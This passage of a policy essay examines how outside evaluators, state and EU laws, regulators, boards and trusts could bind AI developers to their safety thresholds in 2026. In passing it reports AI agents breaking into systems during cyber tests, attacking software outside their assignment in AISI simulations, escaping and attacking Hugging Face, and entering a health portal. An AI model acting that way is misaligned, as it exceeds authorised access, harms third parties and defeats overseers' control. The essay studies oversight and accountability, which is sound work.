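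METR also tests models before release, but it has seen more of the evidence behind developers' decisions when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025, METR saw the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. For a later review, it read a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This is close to what an outsider would need to judge whether Anthropic had explained away a bad result.

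These reviews come late, however. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, so they could not affect what the company decided in August. They can still affect how much people trust Anthropic's next decision.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models for a joint report in early 2026. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. According to one reader, METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could have left the project silently and that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. If a company can leave without anyone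 knowing it took part, outsiders can't treat its absence as a bad sign.

None of these testers, including the two government institutes, can stop a release under these arrangements. A developer can also stop the testing. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026 after the break-ins by its models, and resumed them under new rules, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had good reason to halt them, since such tests usually weaken the model's safeguards and reward it for getting around obstacles. In a separate incident, agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

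### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. The terms they have since agreed vary a lot, according to UA.News (*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*) and thezvi (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The table also includes an earlier OpenAI pilot, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

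| | People and time | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Two researchers for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | A broad summary; OpenAI could remove sensitive details, and the evaluators could not reveal that it had |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six researchers | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can't block publication; it can remove narrow categories of information, and METR may say so |
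| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

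Anthropic's terms for METR are the best of these for outsiders, because readers can learn that something was removed and whether METR thought that was justified. But groups such as SecureBio, which do narrower reviews, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors OpenAI chose in November will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might find that a model had tried to deceive its developers, for example, without learning whether OpenAI's rules required the company to stop using the model. Transluce may come closer to checking this in 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect release decisions.

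OpenAI also limits what assessors can learn from its staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

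Companies have real secrets to protect, and some worry that evaluators will take them to rivals. METR, an evaluator, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. thezvi thinks that neither company has fully delivered the access it promised, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Protecting secrets is a good reason to control what information evaluators take away, but a much weaker reason to stop them from asking whether the company followed its own rules.

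Even with full access, a small team can miss a lot. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a reply from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that banks get whole teams of inspectors and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his point. Three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

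### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI included some of the findings in the system card it published on 3 September, when the rollout began. In difficult simulated security exercises, the model attacked software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade internet access. OpenAI's launch announcement left out these results, as Gooding notes, and instead cited a test in which GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did 48% of the time.

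On 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, AISI published the simulations described earlier, which ranked the two models in the opposite order. GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with the classifiers that normally block such attacks switched off. AISI concluded only that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, according to Help Net Security.

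These findings don't prove that OpenAI should have held the model back, since clear instructions prevented nearly all of the attacks in the first set of tests and OpenAI had added monitoring that could interrupt the model. But AISI could only report what it found. OpenAI decided whether 60 attacks in 499 runs were acceptable, and it had not published a limit for such a result beforehand. Anyone who relied on the launch announcement would have thought the new model was much better than the old one at staying within its limits.

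When AISI publishes a bad result also affects the comparison of D and R. If it publishes before a release, the developer has to expect more damage to its reputation from releasing the model. If it publishes afterwards, the developer has already made its choice, and the result mainly affects how much people trust the developer next time.

If AISI published by release day, its reports could be rushed. AISI published its report on how well GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network two weeks after the model's release. According to Help Net Security, AISI disclosed in the report that a faulty router setting had given the models a better starting position than intended. A hurried team might have missed this and overstated the danger. To give AISI more time, developers could agree to provide the final model a fixed number of weeks before release and let AISI publish on release day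 whatever it had confirmed by then.

### When the developer pays the auditor

Outside evaluators may also hesitate to report bad results if they depend on the developer for money. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI pays some assessors in money or computing power and says the payment never depends on the results, according to Stan Ventures. Assessors may still hesitate to report bad results if they want to be hired again.

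The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must submit yearly pollution audits. They normally choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. For two years, these factories had randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

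Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their characters. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show precisely how much each contributed.

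Assigning auditors to AI developers could make honest reports more likely. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, hopes to keep the contract for five more years, and thinks a damning report would raise the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor an expected $5 million. If a second team rechecks 20% of audits and always catches a false one, the penalty for lying has to be at least $25 million to offset that loss. If someone else assigns and pays the auditor, honesty costs nothing, and even a small penalty is enough to deter lying.

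The finding about auditors probably applies to AI evaluations better than the finding about emissions does. An evaluator that covers its own costs can still lose access to the developer's model, so it has some of the same reasons to be lenient. But Gujarat's factories faced numerical legal limits and a regulator that could punish them, so they had a reason to pollute less once the audits became accurate. A developer that faces no penalty for a bad report has less reason to change its model.

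Rechecking is also harder in AI. A second team can rerun a capability test if the developer keeps the same version of the model, but two honest experts may disagree about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors, and few groups can do this work. The trial doesn't show that today's AI evaluators are dishonest. METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring even though OpenAI controlled their access.

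### Staff who speak up

Employees may be the only people who know that a developer ignored a failed test. If 20 employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. That falls to 23% if only five know, and to 40% if all 20 know but fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting it.

That fear is realistic. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He thinks the firings may discourage others from talking to the new assessors, whether or not they were justified. All three researchers say the assessors' terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

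California's SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Since the law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, this should cover reports that a company ignored its own threshold. The law doesn't extend the same protection to an employee who goes to a journalist. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, but a person who uses it is easier to identify if only five people knew about the test.

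## Laws and regulators that can impose the consequence

So far the developer has judged its own model, and outsiders who disagreed could do little more than object. A law can change this by adding a fine to R, which is what the developer loses by reneging, or by giving the decision to someone else. American states have mostly added fines, which are small.

### What the laws require

A law can require a developer to publish safety rules, follow them, or let an auditor check whether it did. The developer still sets the threshold unless the law requires it to meet someone else's standard before releasing a model.

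California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework of rules. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must send a state office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

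SB 53 does not let the state stop a release, and it does not require a delay after a failed evaluation. The developer's framework must describe its thresholds and safeguards, but the developer chooses them. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That bill would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A draft of SB 53 included yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law does not.

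As introduced in 2025, SB 813, another California bill, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models against outside standards. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. A developer whose model failed would have lacked that defence but could still have sold the model.

New York weakened its RAISE Act before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version closely follows California's law. Its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations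 (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law dropped outside audits but still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the law may become more demanding without another vote.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An independent auditor will check each year whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements. The state may also publish a list of compliant developers, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). A developer might mind being left off that list more than the fine, especially if hospitals or government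 departments use the list to choose suppliers.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an outside standard. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, using criteria they propose themselves. The Commission can then disagree, which no American state can do under the laws described here.

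The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV Profit.

| | What can lead to a penalty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Start | Power to stop a release |
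|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Missing or false reports; breaking one's own framework | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | None |
| California, SB 813, as introduced | Failing to keep a voluntary certificate | Private bodies licensed by the state | Loss of a defence in court | Proposed in 2025 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Missing or false reports | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | None |
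| Illinois, SB 315 | Missing or false reports; no audit | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act | Failing to assess or reduce systemic risk; disobeying the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House accord | Nothing | Nobody | None | September 2026 | None |

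### Lowering the rule before breaking it

SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, but the developer can still change that framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer whose model has just failed an evaluation could therefore raise the threshold, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later, while complying with its framework throughout. Some developers revise their frameworks often, so the change might not look unusual.

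An audit like the one Illinois requires would not solve this, because the auditor can check whether the developer followed the version in force in March but cannot rule on whether the developer should have weakened it in April.

The developer can also put its more demanding promises in a voluntary document, separate from the one it writes for the law, and breaking them may not lead to a fine. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. There may be innocent reasons for this, since a legal filing has to cover topics that a company's own policy need not.

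Enforcing rules that developers write for themselves can discourage them from writing clear ones. A developer can be caught breaking a promise to stop training at a stated score, but almost never a promise to "take appropriate measures." The maximum fine is $1 million, so this probably has little effect on what companies write. The effect would be larger if legislators raised the fines and left the rest of the law unchanged.

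SB 53 limits the loophole in some ways. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company justified a change by calling the old threshold scientifically flawed, but its internal emails discussed only the launch date, the attorney general could argue that the justification was misleading. Safety staff who reported it to him would have legal protection from retaliation. The law also requires the framework to describe how the developer updates it. If a company wrote that changes take 60 days, skipping the wait would be a violation.

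Legislators could close most of the gap by requiring, as suggested earlier, that a weaker rule not apply to a model the developer has already begun to test. That would be a much smaller step than writing the thresholds into law, and it would leave technical decisions to the people who understand the tests.

### The fines and the price of waiting

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $62,500 a minute. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in 16 minutes and $3 million in 48. The revenue figure comes from a prospectus, and companies don't usually have half-year figures in a prospectus audited.

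This comparison exaggerates how small the fines are, because a delayed release doesn't stop sales of older models. Even so, a $1 million fine equals only about seven hours of revenue from the new model in the earlier example, which would earn $100 million a month.

That example also assumed a 20% chance of a $500 million fine, far more than any of the state laws allows for a single violation. Without that fine, R falls from $600 million to $500 million. The developer still complies when its rival is six months behind, because complying costs only $400 million. When the rival is three weeks behind, complying costs $1.3 billion, and the developer is $800 million better off breaking its promise. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would change neither decision.

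The European fine could be large enough to make a developer keep its promise. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of the year matched the first half, the maximum fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be about $980 million. In the close race, the developer would keep its promise if it saw at least an 82% chance of having to pay that much. That is a high chance to assign to the maximum fine, which a court might reduce. The Commission also calculates the limit from the previous year's revenue, which is much lower for a company that is growing quickly. Google's parent, Alphabet, had audited revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so its limit based on that year would be $10.5 billion.

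An order to withdraw the model might worry a developer more than the fine, because it would remove the sales that made breaking the promise worthwhile. But the order would apply only in Europe, so customers elsewhere could keep using the model.

A small maximum penalty can also add up if a court finds many violations. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated a state law 75,000 times, with a limit of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations. To offset the $800 million in the close race, California would have to prove 800 violations at the maximum penalty. That seems unlikely for one broken promise about one model, though a judge might count each day or each missing safeguard separately.

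### What enforcers have done so far

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safeguards and approval. The request is part of a lawsuit he filed in June, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI's executives had said that governments needed to act, which the motion described as asking "the government to tie them to the mast," according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

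The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. It fairly describes what a company wants if it thinks it should stop but doesn't trust itself to. OpenAI answered that it had already paused its most capable models and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. Its position is consistent, because a court order against OpenAI alone would place the full burden of stopping on it while its rivals carried on.

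The order Florida seeks against OpenAI would probably have limited reach. The state relies on a consumer-protection law whose injunctions are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* doubts that such injunctions could control what OpenAI develops elsewhere. The motion was still pending on 6 October, when The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) discussed it, and by then OpenAI had decided on its own to resume training. There seem to be no reports of a ruling since.

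Uthmeier used OpenAI's candour as evidence. His motion quotes the company's chief scientist and a new board member, Paul Christiano, who saw "a meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. If courts punish companies for admitting danger, their lawyers will advise them to admit less, and outsiders will learn less from a bad test result. Courts could reduce this problem by being more lenient with a company that gave an honest warning and acted on it.

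Other American authorities have mostly investigated. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that advertises a safety rule and ignores it. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that forbids a repeat, and breaking that order can be very expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle a claim that it had broken a privacy order from 2012. An FTC order could therefore attach a serious penalty to a voluntary promise, but only after the company had broken it once.

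A group of 42 state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI in June, but none had sued by August. California's attorney general sued in November. His office had earlier declined to say whether it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

In Europe, the Commission's AI Office begins by asking developers for information, and can fine them if they refuse or give false answers. But it can ask useful questions only if it knows that something has happened. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* found that OpenAI had not reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office that its agent had entered an Australian health portal. It may not have had to report this, because developers must report only "serious" incidents, such as those that cause deaths,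 serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

California's definition of a reportable incident has a similar gap. Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already caused harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into another company and did little damage might not count. A failed evaluation doesn't count on its own, so the state may first learn of it from the report the developer publishes when it releases the model.

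### Honest tests need a remedy

A regulator that can punish a developer may still prefer not to. Bank supervisors have faced the same choice, because a bank that fails an official test may need public money, and news of its failure can cause the bank run the supervisors wanted to prevent.

In early 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors estimated how much the 19 largest US banks would lose in a deep recession. They published each bank's results in May. Ten banks fell short, by about $75 billion in total, and had six months to raise the money. The US Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't find private investors. Nearly all of them found investors, and only GMAC, which mostly financed cars, needed more money from the government.

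European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed seven, with a total shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed. Four months later Ireland had to accept an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. In the next test, in July 2011, eight banks failed, with a total shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Belgian and French bank, passed comfortably, but governments had to rescue it and break it up that October.

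European governments had good reason not to examine their banks too closely. Each would have had to rescue its own failing banks, several could barely borrow, and national supervisors supplied much of the analysis. The 2010 stress test also ignored losses on most of the government bonds that worried investors. *Runs versus Lemons*, by Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon, later modeled this problem. In the model, a government with the money to stop a bank run can risk revealing which banks are weak, while one without it reveals less.

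Spain's experience fits this explanation. In June 2012 other euro countries agreed to lend up to €100 billion for its banks. That September the consulting firm Oliver Wyman tested the banks and found that they needed nearly €60 billion, more than 20 times the shortfall found in the whole of Europe a year earlier. Spain's recession had deepened in the meantime, which explains some of the difference. The American test had advantages besides the Treasury's promise, because the government had already put a lot of capital into the banks. But all these cases suggest that supervisors find more failures when they have something to offer the firms that fail.

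Suppose an AI regulator expects a failed model to do $600 million of harm if released, as in the earlier grey-zone example. If blocking the model for six months would cost the country $900 million, a regulator that weighs this cost against the harm will allow the release. If government engineers could help the developer finish its safeguards in three months, blocking would cost about $450 million, and the regulator would block the model.

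For AI, the equivalent of the Treasury's capital would be help that lets a developer recover quickly from a failed evaluation. Security agencies, for example, could help the developer protect its model weights. A rule that also made rivals with similar models wait would help even more. No such scheme exists, so a regulator that failed a leading model today could delay it but could do little to help its developer recover.

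### Firms that a state thinks it needs

Forbearance is a regulator's decision not to impose a penalty it is entitled to. It can be sensible, since a fine that bankrupts a useful company may do more harm than the violation did. But even when each decision can look sensible, companies that expect forbearance become careless, much as people build on a flood plain when they expect the government to protect them.

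In the 1980s American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings banks stay open, partly because closing them would have used up the deposit insurance fund. Their owners had nothing left to lose, so many made risky loans in the hope of recovering. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later estimated that the crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Governments have even stronger reasons to be lenient with AI developers. A government may want their models for its army and intelligence agencies, and it may believe that a rival country will overtake it if its developers slow down. In September, Trump dismissed the campaign to pace the frontier by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a developer with enough government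 work might be exempt from its own safety rules in the projects where a failure would be most dangerous.

Congress responded to the savings bank crisis with a 1991 law that took away some of the regulators' discretion. Under the law, a bank whose capital falls below certain levels faces fixed restrictions. If its capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have to close it or take control of it within 90 days. An AI law could similarly require a regulator to block a model within two weeks of a failed evaluation, or publish its reasons for not doing so. Courts and voters could later refer to those reasons.

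Such a rule works only as well as the measurement that triggers it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2011 that the 1991 law had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank's capital falls only after the bank has been in trouble for some time. AI evaluations err in the opposite direction at least as often, because a model may score high on an easy test well before it poses any real danger. An automatic block based on a poor test would stop many harmless models, and the regulator would soon look for exceptions. Automatic penalties are therefore better suited to results that are hard to dispute, such as an actual break-in, than to scores near a threshold.

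### A power to block models

In June 2026 Amodei called for a government agency that could stop dangerous models. He wrote that the release of models that were not safe enough should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspections of aircraft. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he limited the proposed power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

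Amodei expanded the proposal in his November essay. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, summarises its five principles. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or private groups they license, would test it, and outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. An agency would set capability thresholds in advance and stop any model that crossed one without the required safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

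This would change the developer's decision far more than a fine would. If the agency can enforce its order, the developer can no longer choose to pay R and release the model. The power to block internal use would also apply to models that a company never sells, which the state laws barely cover. Because the rule would bind all American frontier companies, a developer would lose fewer customers by waiting.

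The agency would need enough staff to finish its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposed US framework on this point. Under that framework, CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release but could not block it, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI finished 60% of its tests in time, the other 40% of models could be released without a result. If developers instead had to wait for the test to finish, an understaffed agency could hold back a safe model for months. Letting the agency extend the deadline once, with a published reason, would probably avoid the worst of both problems.

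Critics say that Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford heavy regulation that new ones can't. It also points to the evaluators' connections. METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, received funding from an organisation that Karnofsky co-founded, and Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Hot Air claims that Anthropic's associates would end up auditing everyone. It also cites a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use and a tenth of California's threshold.

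The complaint about the limit is valid if the draft has no other exemption for small companies. Spending $20 million on compliance would ruin a company with $30 million in revenue, though it would be trivial for Anthropic. Congress could fix this by copying California's limits. The complaint about evaluators is a reason for the government to choose them or do the testing itself, which the Institute for Security and Technology thinks could be faster and more independent when there are only about five frontier developers. Neither objection is a reason not to block a dangerous model, and Anthropic would have to obey the same agency.

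The worry about arbitrary power is harder to answer, because the US government has already stopped models without a law like the one Amodei wants. In June, days after Amodei first published his proposal, the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as thezvi reported in *AI #173*. Officials blamed a jailbreak that Amazon had told them about. By thezvi's account, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix the security flaws in a piece of code, and two older models easily found the same flaws. Fable and Mythos were still unavailable a week later. The government said they could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, but thezvi thought a fix was impossible without ruining Fable's ability to write software.

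thezvi was on Anthropic's side in this dispute, and officials may have had reasons they didn't publish. But no developer could have learned from the episode which test its next model had to pass. Arbitrary decisions also weaken deterrence. In the earlier deterrence example, making a model safe cut its chance of failing from 60% to 10%. If officials ignored the test in half of all cases and blocked 35% of those models for political reasons, the chances would be 47.5% and 22.5%. Making the model safe would then help only half as much.

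Amodei wants a defined administrative process and guarantees against political favouritism. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Published thresholds, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would all help, and would make the power less arbitrary than the one the White House has already used. The June shutdown therefore in some ways supports the case for Amodei's law.

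Foreign developers would mostly escape the consequence. Freedom Bunker notes that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a model in November that ranked 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei himself thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is nine months, and American developers must wait 75 days with each new generation of models while Chinese developers don't, the lead would be gone after four generations.

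That calculation assumes all progress stops during the wait, but developers could still use their older models for research and sell the new one. If the wait slowed them by a third, the lead would last about ten generations. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which could slow Chinese developers at the same time. An American law could cover foreign models sold in the United States, as the EU's does in Europe, but it couldn't recall weights that anyone can download. Foreign competition is therefore a stronger objection to long or repeated waits than to blocking the occasional model that fails a serious test.

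## Boards, contracts, liability and insurance as binding devices

A developer can make its promises more credible without a new law by giving someone else the power to stop a release, or by arranging to lose money if it releases a model that failed a safety evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic have done some of the first, but most ideas for the second are still proposals.

| Device | Who holds the power | What triggers it | How it could be undone | Status |
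|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit | The committee's judgment | The nonprofit's board changes its authority | In use |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake | Certain Risk Reports; otherwise the trustees' judgment about directors | Founders and employees overrule it | In use |
| Lawsuits by investors | Shareholders and courts | A misleading statement | Settlement | In force |
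| Liability for harm | Victims and courts | An injury | Settlement or bankruptcy | In force |
| Insurance tied to test results | An insurer | A failed evaluation | The developer changes insurer | Proposal |
| Conditions in commercial contracts | A cloud provider or customer | Whatever the contract says | Both sides agree to drop them | Proposal |
| A bond | An independent panel | Releasing a failed model | The recipient waives it | Proposal |

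### A committee that can halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware statement, reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, has nearly the same wording. Neither passage requires the committee to act when a model fails a safety evaluation.

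On safety questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example with a rival three weeks behind, lost revenue made up $1.2 billion of the $1.3 billion cost of complying, so directors who followed this rule would find it much easier to delay. But they could still argue that letting a less careful rival get ahead would harm humanity, which is close to Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause.

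The committee has used its power at least twice. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that he also said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee can slow a release, but it would be stronger if outsiders knew which models it had delayed and how much the delays had cost.

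The committee has four part-time members, and three of them also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI had agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but after ten months it had not named one. It is unclear whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes by OpenAI's agents before the agents attacked Hugging Face, or whether it had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

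The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period and gives him no explicit veto. Still, OpenAI can't end the memorandum without his written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. Delaware's attorney general told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. These constraints make the committee's power harder to remove than a promise in OpenAI's framework, which the company can rewrite by itself.

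### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over releases. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for a Risk Report only when it relies heavily on the argument, described earlier, that it adds little to the existing risk. Otherwise, the executives only have to tell the trust what they decided. Executives who conclude that the risk is low therefore don't need the trustees' approval, which gives them another reason to reach that conclusion. The trustees can request an outside review of the report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers it picks.

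The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors, though it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and that any four of them can decide how to cast those votes. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

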